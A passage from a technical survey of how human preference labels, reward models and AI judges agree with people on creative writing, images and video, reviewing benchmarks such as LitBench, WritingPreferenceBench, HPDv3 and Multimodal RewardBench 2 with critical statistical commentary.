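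Raters in HPDv2 agreed less when the generators they compared were similar in quality than when one was much better, which fits the theory of shrinking quality gaps. As the best generators become closer in quality, new labels will probably get noisier even if raters are just as careful.

Raters of generated video disagree more about some qualities than others. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined samples from Video-Bench, a set of 8,799 generated videos that four raters each scored on nine dimensions. It counted a video's ratings as consistent if all four matched, or if a single rating differed from the rest by no more than one point. By that standard, 28.8% of the samples were inconsistent on action, which concerns whether the video shows what the prompt describes, and 42.9% were inconsistent on motion effects. The disagreement about motion matters because movement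 is the main thing a video reward model has to judge that an image model does not. The paper also found that reward models trained on pairs of videos lost more accuracy as noise in the ratings increased than models trained on each video's own score.

One response to disagreement is to train only on clear cases, as HPDv3 does with its confidence threshold. This removes careless labels, but it also removes honest differences of taste. A Bradley-Terry model trained without pairs on which people split 60 to 40 doesn't learn to give the two items in such a pair nearly equal scores, so it will tend to be overconfident on the pairs where people differ most.

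### Professional writers and ordinary readers

Crowd workers ranked the best poems lowest in the poetry experiment described earlier, which suggests that the choice of rater matters more for writing than for most tasks. *Art or Artifice?* (2024), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, used expert raters. Ten creative writers assessed 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models, using 14 yes/no tests of qualities such as originality and elaboration. The models' stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests as the professionals' stories. The study included no ordinary readers, so it can't show that they disagree with experts, and its models were far weaker than today's.

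In a later study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had three chatbots and writers with graduate training imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. A panel of 159 experts and lay readers judged the same passages, choosing between human and AI writing without knowing which was which. When the chatbots worked from prompts alone, experts strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers gave mixed verdicts. The experts' odds ratio for choosing AI on quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference.

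The result reversed when the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Experts now preferred the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style, and lay readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. The gap between expert and lay taste therefore varied with the kind of writing, and was wide for ordinary chatbot prose but much narrower for the fine-tuned prose. This is a problem for reward models because developers usually collect labels on ordinary chatbot prose, where lay labels would barely reflect the experts' strong preference. However, the passages were short imitations, so they provide little evidence about plot or how a whole story holds together.

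In August 2026, newspapers reported that readers prefer stories by AI. The reports were based on *Bot or not* by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. Each participant in the main experiment read one story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Half were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. The published version had 1,682 readers, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). They rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. But they rated AI stories another 3% higher if they believed a person had written them, so they preferred the AI's text while still favoring human authorship.

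The study had many readers but only six stories. Three were by human authors and three were AI versions based on them, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Adding readers makes the ratings of those six stories more precise but doesn't show whether the result would hold for other stories. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used a design better suited to that question. A hundred students and ChatGPT wrote 200 stories for the same 100 prompts, and each reader received one at random, so no single story could decide the outcome.

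Earlier results favoured the human stories instead. In work that appeared in 2024, Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu also used human and ChatGPT versions of the same stories and swapped some of the labels. They report in Down To Earth that over 2,000 people took part and that in three experiments the human stories were generally more "transporting". The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* summarises the same experiments. Better models could explain the change, or the choice of stories could, since each team used only a handful.

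*Bot or not* included no group of professional writers, but its second and third experiments offer a hint about expertise. About 900 people read one story by a person and one by AI, and guessed who wrote them. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. People who said they knew AI well did better, but those who said they knew fiction well did not. This is limited evidence about expert judgement, because recognising AI writing is a different skill from judging a story, and reading a lot of fiction is not the same as writing it for a living.

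### Checklists in place of clicks

Asking raters why they chose an output is the most direct way to find out. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), raters write one or more criteria in full sentences, then mark for each criterion whether output A is better, B is better or the two are equal. The same pair can therefore get opposite labels, such as A for lighting and B for accuracy, a conflict that a single overall choice would hide. The researchers did all the labelling themselves, so the criteria reflect their own ideas of what matters.

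*VisionReward* fixes the criteria in advance. Its checklist has 61 yes/no questions for images and 64 for videos, which divide broad qualities into small steps. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer the questions as the human raters had, and then combined its answers in a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no, and wᵢ is the weight of that question. The researchers learned the weights from ordinary preference pairs by fitting a logistic regression that uses the difference between the two outputs' answers to predict which output people chose. This is the Bradley-Terry model, except that the score must be a weighted sum of checklist answers.

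Suppose a checklist gives smooth movement a weight of 0.9, correct hands 0.7 and attractive lighting 0.6. A clip with smooth movement and correct hands scores 1.6, and one with correct hands and attractive lighting scores 1.3. The model gives the first clip a 57% chance of winning. If people who compare clips overvalue lighting, its weight will be too high. A developer can see this bias in the checklist and change the weight, but the checklist does not remove the bias by itself.

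*VisionReward* reports a large gain over VideoScore, an earlier video reward model, but mostly on its own test set of 1,000 video pairs. There, its model picked the human choice 72.1% of the time, excluding ties, against 54.9% for VideoScore. The test clips came from the same three generators as the pairs used to set the model's weights. On GenAI-Bench, which other researchers built, the lead over VideoScore shrank to 3 points, 74.4% against 71.4%, and PickScore, an image reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, did slightly better than both at 75.4%. On HPDv2 images, the checklist reached 81.7%, slightly below the 83.3% of the scalar model trained on that dataset, but people can inspect the checklist's score.

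This dataset required the most labelling of any in the table, with about 5 million answers for images and videos together. After rebalancing, the researchers trained on roughly 187,000 of them, less than 4%. A team repeating the work could perhaps do much less labelling by asking fewer questions about each item, although Xu and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of questions in the checklist.

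### Written critiques

Raters of text can explain their choices in their own words. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these explanations to correct a weakness in how generative reward models are trained. The usual method rewards the model whenever its verdict matches the human choice. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model that reasons badly still matches the human choice about half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

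EnGRICH adds a second model, called MetaCritic, which works only during training. One part of it learns from human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. The other part checks the reward model's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the three counts, the critique's quality is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

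so a false statement costs more than an omission. A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model earns −1 for an output in the wrong format, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λq for a right one, where λ sets how much the critique counts. Wrong verdicts earn nothing for a good critique, because otherwise the model could collect reward for plausible criticism that leads to the wrong choice.

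When every verdict in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair. MetaCritic then gives the model its list of points and prompts it to revise one of the failed critiques, without revealing which output people chose. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed one.

The extra labour is modest because only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs need a human critique, and the rest need only a label. Li, Wang and colleagues report gains over the methods they compared on all seven benchmarks, including LitBench's Reddit stories, with two underlying models. The evidence for fiction is indirect because the critiques all came from HelpSteer3, a separate collection, while the LitBench training pairs had only votes. Another language model also turned the human critiques into lists of points, so the reward model's training depends partly on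 which points that model selected.

### Predicting a spread of ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues used only ordinary preference pairs from chat data to train models that predict a range of scores. Zhai and colleagues tried the idea for video, where Video-Bench supplies four ratings per dimension, or about 317,000 in all. Their reward model predicts a probability distribution over scores, and its training loss includes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn the prediction into the target.

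The target, though, is a single score. Before training the reward model, Zhai and colleagues trained a scorer on the videos whose raters agreed and used it to replace the ratings of the others. If the prediction has mean μ and standard deviation σ and the target is the single score y, the squared form of the distance is

W² = (μ − y)² + σ²

The loss therefore falls as the predicted spread shrinks, and it is lowest when all the probability is on y. If two people rate a video 1 and two rate it 5, the video still gets a single calibrated number, and the loss doesn't reward the model for showing that the raters disagreed. Using the four raw ratings as the target would preserve the disagreement, because the best prediction would then put half the probability on 1 and half on 5.

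Adding the distance to the loss raised agreement with human choices from 59.0% to 60.6% on action and from 68.3% to 71.7% on motion effects, counting ties. The test had 100 pairs, so these gains are about two and three pairs, and they could easily disappear with a different sample of videos.

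## Do reward models and judges agree with people about writing?

Researchers usually test a reward model or judge by its held-out agreement, the share of unseen preference pairs on which it picks the same output as people did. Guessing scores 50%. Results conflict on two creative writing benchmarks. On LitBench, the better untrained judges agree with readers about 70% of the time, and training a reward model to write out its reasoning makes it less accurate. On WritingPreferenceBench, judges barely beat guessing, and a reward model that writes out its reasoning scores highest.

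### LitBench and the votes of Reddit readers

Fein and colleagues applied the same vote and posting-time filters to their test pairs as to their training pairs. They also removed stories shorter than 50 words or longer than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They grouped the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until longer and shorter stories won equally often, so that length would not predict the winner. This left 2,480 test pairs, with stories averaging 550 words. The test stories date from 2023 or later, and those in the 43,827 training pairs are older.

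Ten language models that had not been trained to judge writing matched people's preferences between 58% and 73% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 73.1%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71.0% and GPT-4.1 at 70.2%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 58.1%, but a scalar reward model that Fein and colleagues trained from a Llama model of that size reached 78%. A generative reward model that answered only "A" or "B" also reached 78%.

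Part of the judges' score may come from familiarity with Reddit. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and used whichever worked best for each family of models. In three of the six, the judge had to pick the story that would get more upvotes, so some judges may have predicted popularity instead of assessing the writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, may also have been trained on some of the test stories.

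The filters mattered more than the amount of data. Fein and colleagues trained a scalar model with 1 billion parameters on two less strictly filtered versions of the collection. Agreement levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, and at 70% with 1.03 million pairs whose selection accounted for posting time but not length. Training on the much smaller filtered set gave higher agreement than either. Some of that advantage arises because the test pairs passed the same filters. Longer and shorter stories win equally often in the test, so a model gains nothing there by favouring longer ones, even if readers really do prefer them.

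Votes are also noisy labels. A story with 14 upvotes can count as better than one with 10, but if 24 readers chose at random between two equally good stories, there would be a 54% chance of a gap at least that large. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people upvote partly for social reasons and that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged. They read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a good joke, while losers tended to be dry or confusing rather than ungrammatical. A reward model trained on these votes learns what one forum's users enjoy, which may differ from what an editor or a poetry reader would choose.

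Fein and colleagues then tested whether the scalar model's rankings matched people's preferences for stories written by AI. For each of 40 prompts, they took the stories that the model ranked first and last among 64 written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Of 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain, 10 to 13 compared each pair. The workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs.

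The paper presents this as evidence that such reward models "can indeed judge creative quality". The margin is small, though, for a comparison between the stories that the reward model ranked first and last out of 64. Agreement was bound to fall somewhat from 78%, because one worker's choice is noisier than a vote total. Even so, workers chose the story ranked last about four times in ten.

### Reading the tables of WritingPreferenceBench

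*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which uses trained annotators instead of votes. Twenty language models wrote five responses each to prompts in 51 categories, from poetry and fantasy to product manuals. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. In each pair, at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length.

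The paper reports average agreement of 52.7% for scalar reward models and 53.9% for 14 untrained judges, and calls both indistinguishable from chance. The individual results are less clear-cut than the averages, and one generative reward model reached 81.8% on the English pairs. The paper concludes that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites it in arguing that single scores and simple pairwise verdicts miss much of what makes a text good.

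| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar, built for mathematics | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

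A model guessing at random on 1,200 pairs would score between 47% and 53% about 19 times in 20. RM-Mistral scored 62.6%, far above that range and matching the score of the larger of the two DeepSeek-based models that write out their reasoning.

The two lowest English scores look like an error. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have the same English average and the same percentage in seven of the eight genres, to one decimal place. They differ only on functional documents, at 48.0% and 49.0%. Two models of different sizes, one of them built to judge mathematics, would almost never match this closely, so most of one row is probably a copy of the other. Excluding all of AceMath's scores and Skywork's English scores raises the scalar average from 52.7% to 54.9%, which is still low.

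Most of the evidence that reasoning helps comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The six generative results average about 65%, but the four from other models average 58%. All three generative models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Two of them have 7 billion parameters, yet they are 25 points apart in English, and reasoning can't explain that gap because both models do it.

Length might explain some of this result. The paper describes its pairs as matched for length, but the winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, because some very long winners pull up the average. The standard deviation of the winners' lengths is also three times that of the losers'. In Chinese, the winners are 28% longer on average. A reward model that favors long texts could therefore score above 50% without judging the writing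 at all. The paper doesn't give the score for always choosing the longer text, which readers would need to interpret the 81.8%.

The annotators' guidelines describe a score of 1 as formulaic or flawed, with examples that include awkward word choice and a response in the wrong language. The losing Chinese texts average 1.1. Some pairs that passed the screening may therefore test whether a model notices plain faults, not only whether it shares people's taste. If so, the scores near 50% are harder to explain as disagreement over fine points of style.

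Some of the most striking results by genre come from very small samples. According to the paper's summary, individual models range from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres. Both figures are for Chinese poetry and come from different models. The percentages there fit a set of 11 pairs, which makes these scores 2 and 9 correct answers. A model that guesses has about a 3% chance of getting 2 or fewer right, and the same chance of getting 9 or more. The tables contain 42 results that each seem to be based on 11 pairs, so guessing alone should produce two or three scores this extreme.

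The results on the English scripts are harder to explain by luck. The percentages are consistent with a test of 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%. Three of them got only 4 pairs right, which a model guessing at random would do about once in 800 attempts. Those judges probably share a preference that conflicts with the annotators', but 23 pairs are too few to identify it.

### Why judges look better on LitBench

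LitBench uses stories written by people, while WritingPreferenceBench uses texts written by language models. This difference probably matters a lot, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with people fell from 73% on Reddit stories to chance on the AI stories in Fein and colleagues' human check. The raters also changed, from Reddit voters to crowd workers, so authorship may not explain the whole drop.

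The judges seem to have responded to different qualities than the annotators of WritingPreferenceBench did. Another possible explanation is that amateur writers vary more in skill than language models do, which makes the differences easier for a judge to find. But the annotators saw large differences too, giving the winning English texts an average of 2.9 out of 3 and the losing ones 1.6.

The two benchmarks also cover different kinds of writing. LitBench contains only short stories from one forum, whose users like twists and jokes. WritingPreferenceBench includes CVs, advertising copy and the humour of online subcultures, so a judge that is accurate on short stories may be inaccurate on, for example, parodies of gaming slang.

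Newer judges have not closed the gap. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested models including GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. With a plain prompt, agreement ranged from 51% for the old GPT-4o-mini to 64% for Qwen3-32B, an open model of moderate size, with GPT-5.2 at 53%. The sampling error is about ±6 points, so most of the ranking is uncertain, but none of these models came near 73%. Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57%, while the other models' scores stayed the same or fell slightly.

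Chen and colleagues showed the judges every pair of texts in both orders and averaged the results. Reversing the order changed GPT-4o-mini's choice in 79% of pairs and GPT-5.2's in 46%. A judge that changes its choice is right in one order and wrong in the other, which pulls its score towards 50%. Kimi-K2.6 changed its choice in only 11% of pairs but still agreed with the annotators just 56% of the time, so its low score came mainly from stable preferences that differed from theirs.

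These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since. More recently, in the EnGRICH study of October 2026, Li and colleagues tested six public reward models. On LitBench, the six scored between 57% and 70%, below the 78% reached by models that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes alone. On WQ-Arena, a second set of writing comparisons, they scored between 53% and 59%. The gap on LitBench suggests that training on the right readers' choices still matters more than general ability as an evaluator.

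Judges do better on a third benchmark, but its labels favour them. In *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), models pick the best of four stories in each of 1,133 sets, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o reached 66.3%, and Skywork-Gemma only 32.7%. If each losing story trailed the winner by the same score gap, these results would equal about 86% and 59% accuracy at choosing between two stories. However, four language models supplied the initial rankings. People checked those rankings, and ranked the stories themselves only where the four models strongly disagreed. A judge that shares the four models' preferences therefore has an advantage. The public reward models and judges did markedly worse on the sets where the preferred story was by a person.

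Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward models on about 100,000 story pairs. With the same data, the one built on Qwen3-8B reached 75.0% and the one built on Llama-3.1-8B 61.4%. The underlying model can evidently matter as much as the choice between a scalar and a generative design, which is another reason to be careful with averages over three or four models.

### Does written reasoning help?

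LitBench offers the better comparison of generative reward models with and without reasoning, because Fein and colleagues trained both kinds on the same pairs. Agreement with people was 78% without reasoning and 72% with it, although they also report that agreement rose to 74% for larger reasoning models.

The result applies to one way of teaching a model to reason. Fein and colleagues trained their reward model to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with readers only 70.2% of the time as a judge. The reward model may have learned to judge like a weaker evaluator. The content of an explanation also seems to matter. Across the untrained judges, verdicts were right about 15 percentage points more often when the explanation discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference.

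*Beyond Correctness* didn't make a controlled comparison, because its scalar and generative models differ in training data, training method and underlying model as well as in whether they reason. Its results for judges also suggest that reasoning doesn't help. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English, and Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 68.7%. The paper reports a correlation of only 0.08 between a judge's reasoning ability and its agreement with people.

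Chen and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen3-32B, with and without reasoning. Agreement on the writing pairs was 61.6% without reasoning and 63.9% with it, a difference of six pairs out of 263. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow differing preferences, found the reverse of the main result in *Beyond Correctness*. A leading scalar model did slightly better on writing than on reasoning tasks (67.7% against 65.9%), while a generative one did worse (62.4% against 65.7%). The paper suggests that the varied phrasing and format of long texts may distract generative models, which write out their verdicts.

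Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the training method matters. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 67.0% on LitBench before any of this training. Training it to imitate human critiques of chat answers lowered the score to 63.8%, much as imitation had done for Fein and colleagues. Their full method, which rewards both correct verdicts and critiques that make the right points, raised it to 69.6%. The two runs used different data, and only the second included Reddit pairs, so the whole gain can't be credited to better reasoning. In a cleaner comparison, removing only the reward for good critiques lowered the full method's score by 2.4 points.

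Reasoning therefore seems to add a few points on stories when training checks the content of the reasoning, and to do harm when a model just copies someone else's reasoning. Both effects are much smaller than the 29-point gap that *Beyond Correctness* reports between its best generative model and the average scalar one. Only training experiments can show whether reasoning judges also make better rewards.

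### Scoring creativity one text at a time

Some evaluations ask for a score instead of a choice, and their results can look worse than they are. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) labelled 150 film plots by people as creative and 150 by language models as uncreative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge they tried, rated each plot from 1 to 5 on several qualities. A plot counted as creative if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the human plots and none of the machine-written ones passed, so the judge's accuracy was 51%.

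Yet the judge scored the human plots higher on average, at 2.69 against 2.02 for the machine-written ones (standard deviations 0.76 and 0.55). If the scores roughly follow normal distributions, a human plot would outscore a machine-written one in about 76% of random pairs. The judge gave low scores overall, so a cut-off at 4 hid nearly all of this difference. Picking the best of several plots wouldn't need a cut-off, although filtering training data would.

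The labels are also questionable because they are based on the assumption that human authorship proves creativity. When annotators compared random pairs from the datasets, their choices matched the labels only 73% of the time. So the judge may have been about as good as people at identifying the plots labeled creative.

The judge's failure on research ideas is more convincing. Lu and colleagues took 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from a machine-learning conference and grouped them by their scores for soundness and presentation, so that the main remaining difference would be originality. The judge's average scores for the two sets were almost identical, 2.84 and 2.85, and its accuracy was 54%. In a third task, on unusual uses of everyday objects, the judge gave contradictory answers about 20% of the time when asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional".

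Other judges have favoured AI writing more than people did. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on nine of eleven dimensions and preferred the AI stories on the other two. The language model judge strongly favoured the AI stories on all eleven. On some dimensions it gave every AI story the same score, even though different models had written them, so it could not rank the models on those dimensions. If it were used in reinforcement learning, it would give a group of such stories identical rewards, and the generator would learn nothing from them.

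A judge's scores can even contradict its own choices between pairs of stories. *POLARIS* (2026), which presents a method for training small models to write long stories, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge. Scoring with a rubric, Gemini gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0 and GPT-5.4-mini 74.9. When it compared stories in pairs, Opus won only 9% of the time. Agreement with people measured on pairs may therefore be a poor guide to the scores the same judge would give during training.

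### What held-out agreement cannot show

A model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) makes this point about the expert story tests in *Art or Artifice?*. The verdicts of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 barely correlated with the experts', but the experts agreed only moderately among themselves. Their overall kappa was 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and it ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 on individual tests.

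*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) includes a human comparison, which most benchmarks lack. Three annotators rated 200 stories, and Gemini 3 Flash's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with their median. An individual annotator's correlation with the median of the other two was 0.40. The comparison slightly favours the model, because a median of three people is less noisy than a median of two, but it suggests that 0.44 is near what one person could achieve. LitBench has no equivalent figure for individual readers. One Reddit reader might match the vote totals 65% or 85% of the time, so it is unclear how much room the 78% leaves for improvement.

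Two reward models can agree with people equally often and still have different preferences. If each agrees with people on 78% of pairs, they could disagree with each other on as many as 44%, provided they make their mistakes on different pairs. One might undervalue comedy and the other slow openings, and generators trained on them would come to write different kinds of stories.

The test pairs also stay the same while a generator changes during training, so a small bias can grow. In experiments on stories, Raychev and colleagues found that a reward model's agreement on familiar kinds of pairs did not by itself predict how well it would train a generator.

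## Do image and video reward models agree with people outside their training data?

Several research teams have published both a large set of human choices between images and a reward model trained on it, so researchers can test one team's model on another team's labels. Smaller models lose a lot of accuracy under domain shift, when the outputs they score differ from their training data, and on some outside tests they do no better than guessing. The largest vision-language models lose much less accuracy from one image benchmark to the next, but they still disagree with people on about a quarter of pairs.

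### How the main models are built

PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with their captions by turning each into a vector and comparing the two. Further training on human choices, from Pick-a-Pic for PickScore and HPDv2 for HPSv2, shifts the vectors so that the pictures people preferred score higher. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model trained on captioned pictures, and is further trained on human choices from ImageRewardDB.

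Later models, such as HPSv3 (trained on HPDv3), use larger vision-language models that process the prompt and the picture together. According to *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), HPSv3 gives each picture a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score, which makes its rankings more robust.

UnifiedReward is a reward model for both images and video. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model on about 236,000 examples from existing datasets. About 69,000 examples concern generated images, 67,000 concern generated videos, and 101,000 concern answers to questions about images and videos. The team included the question-answering examples because they expected a model that understands images better to be better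 at judging them. UnifiedReward outputs its judgment as text, either choosing the better of two outputs or scoring a single one. Wang and colleagues kept the source datasets' different scoring scales, so the meaning of a score depends on the instructions given with it. A later version, UnifiedReward-Thinking, outputs its reasoning before its judgment.

VideoReward, by Jie Liu and colleagues, builds on a vision-language model and learns from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It gives each video separate scores for visual quality, motion and match with the prompt, so a developer can see when a clip is sharp but hardly moves. To train a generator on all three scores, the developer still has to decide how much each one counts.

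### The same models on two benchmarks

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which presents a method for writing rubrics automatically, compared these image models on the HPDv3 test set and the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. The HPDv3 test set has 14,400 human judgements, and Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 4,000 expert-labelled pairs across all four of its tasks.

| Evaluator | Type | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image | Change in points |
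|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Built on BLIP | 58.6% | 54.0% | −4.6 |
| PickScore | Built on CLIP | 65.6% | 58.6% | −7.0 |
| HPSv2 | Built on CLIP | 65.3% | 54.7% | −10.6 |
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model trained on HPDv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% | −16.7 |
| UnifiedReward | Vision-language model trained on mixed data | 66.0% | 59.8% | −6.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking | The same, with written reasoning | 68.1% | 66.0% | −2.1 |
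| Qwen3-VL-8B | Small judge | 67.2% | 57.6% | −9.6 |
| GPT-5 | Large judge | 72.4% | 70.5% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large judge | 76.6% | 75.1% | −1.5 |

Of these models, only HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3, and none was trained on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The HPDv3 column therefore already shows HPSv2 and PickScore outside their training data. HPSv2 agreed with people 83.3% of the time on its own dataset, HPDv2, but its agreement was 18 percentage points lower on HPDv3 and another 11 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench 2. PickScore agreed with people on 74.8% of Pick-a-Pic pairs in a test by Ba, Zhang and colleagues (*Enhancing Reward Models for high-quality Image Generation*, 2025), and its agreement was also lower on HPDv3 and lower again on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

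HPSv3 lost 16.7 points, but Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no reward training on HPDv3, also lost 9.6. This suggests that Multimodal RewardBench 2 is harder for small models. By this rough comparison, about 7 of the points HPSv3 lost come from being tested outside its training data. The raters also differ, and experts may want different things from a picture than the people who labelled HPDv3.

HPSv3 beat PickScore by 11 points on HPDv3 but by only 1.6 on Multimodal RewardBench 2, where it beat UnifiedReward by 0.4. If the benchmark's four tasks are equal in size, the text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs and a sampling error of about three points, which is too large to show which of the three models is best. A developer who chose HPSv3 for its score on HPDv3 might gain nothing from that choice on other images.

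UnifiedReward-Thinking scored 2 points higher than UnifiedReward on HPDv3 and 6 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Written reasoning may help most on unfamiliar pairs, but UnifiedReward-Thinking also had extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Richly detailed pictures and newer generators

Ba and colleagues argue that models built on CLIP and BLIP penalise detail that the prompt doesn't mention. Their argument treats a picture's information as the sum of the part it shares with the prompt, S, and the extra part, E. If T is the information in the prompt, the CLIP score behaves roughly like

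S / √(T × (S + E))

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information, and a picture shows all of them plus 5 units of extra detail. Its score is 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. A richer picture with 12 extra units also shows everything in the prompt, but scores only 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50. The formula is an analogy, because CLIP measures the angle between two vectors and not an amount of information, but it explains why the problem would appear only once generators became good. While a generator still leaves out parts of the prompt, a better picture includes more of them and scores higher. Once the picture shows everything in the prompt, further improvement mostly adds extra detail, which lowers the score.

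Ba and colleagues had a language model rewrite 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts in more detail, then used recent generators to make new pictures from them. They compared each new picture with the one a user had preferred for the original prompt. CLIP scored the new picture higher 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 58.0%, HPSv2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%. The team's own reward models scored it higher every time.

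That perfect score calls for caution because nobody voted on these pairs. The new picture counted as better because of how the researchers had made it. The analysis by Pukdee and colleagues implies that training on such pairs can simply teach a reward model to tell the generators apart. On pairs where users had actually chosen between two Pick-a-Pic images, the best of the new models agreed with them 66.4% of the time, 8 percentage points less than PickScore. The experiment shows that older reward models often fail to reward extra detail, but not how much detail people want.

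It is also the closest evidence here on newer generators, but it changes both the prompts and the generator. The drop from HPDv3 to Multimodal RewardBench 2 has a similar problem because the raters and instructions changed as well. To isolate the effect of newer generators, researchers would need the same people to judge pictures that older and newer generators made from the same prompts.

### Spatial relations and image editing

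Spatial relations are easier to test because a picture either matches the description or doesn't. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5 write prompts describing how several objects are arranged, then change one or more of the spatial relations, for example by moving an object from left to right. The same image generator made a picture from each version. The two pictures were therefore similar in style and quality, but only one matched the original prompt. After people checked the results, 365 pairs were left for testing.

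ImageReward picked the correct picture 47.9% of the time, PickScore 50.9% and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, 46.3%, all within the range expected from guessing. UnifiedReward reached 60.5% and HPSv3 65.2%, compared with 89.0% for GPT-5 and 95.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reward model can probably fit most ordinary preference pairs without learning spatial relations, because the two pictures also differ in ways that are easier to detect.

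Small models can learn the skill if their training data require it. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80,000 pairs made in the same way as the test, and its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 95.8%. Because the test matched the training data, this result doesn't show whether the new model can judge other qualities, such as beauty or lighting.

An evaluator of image edits has to compare the result with the original picture as well as with the instruction, because an edit can fail by altering something the user wanted to keep. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* gives no editing scores for the text-to-image models, but it tests EditReward, a reward model specialised for editing. EditReward agreed with people on 67.2% of the editing pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B at 59.2% but behind GPT-5 at 73.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.4%.

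EditReward scored only 56.5% on EditReward-Bench, which comes from the same paper. A benchmark released with a model can evidently be harder for it than outside benchmarks. The large judges also scored low, with GPT-5 at 57.5% and Gemini at 61.2%. EditReward-Bench covers 13 kinds of edit, so a judge that handles common requests well may still fail on many others.

### Video qualities outside the training data

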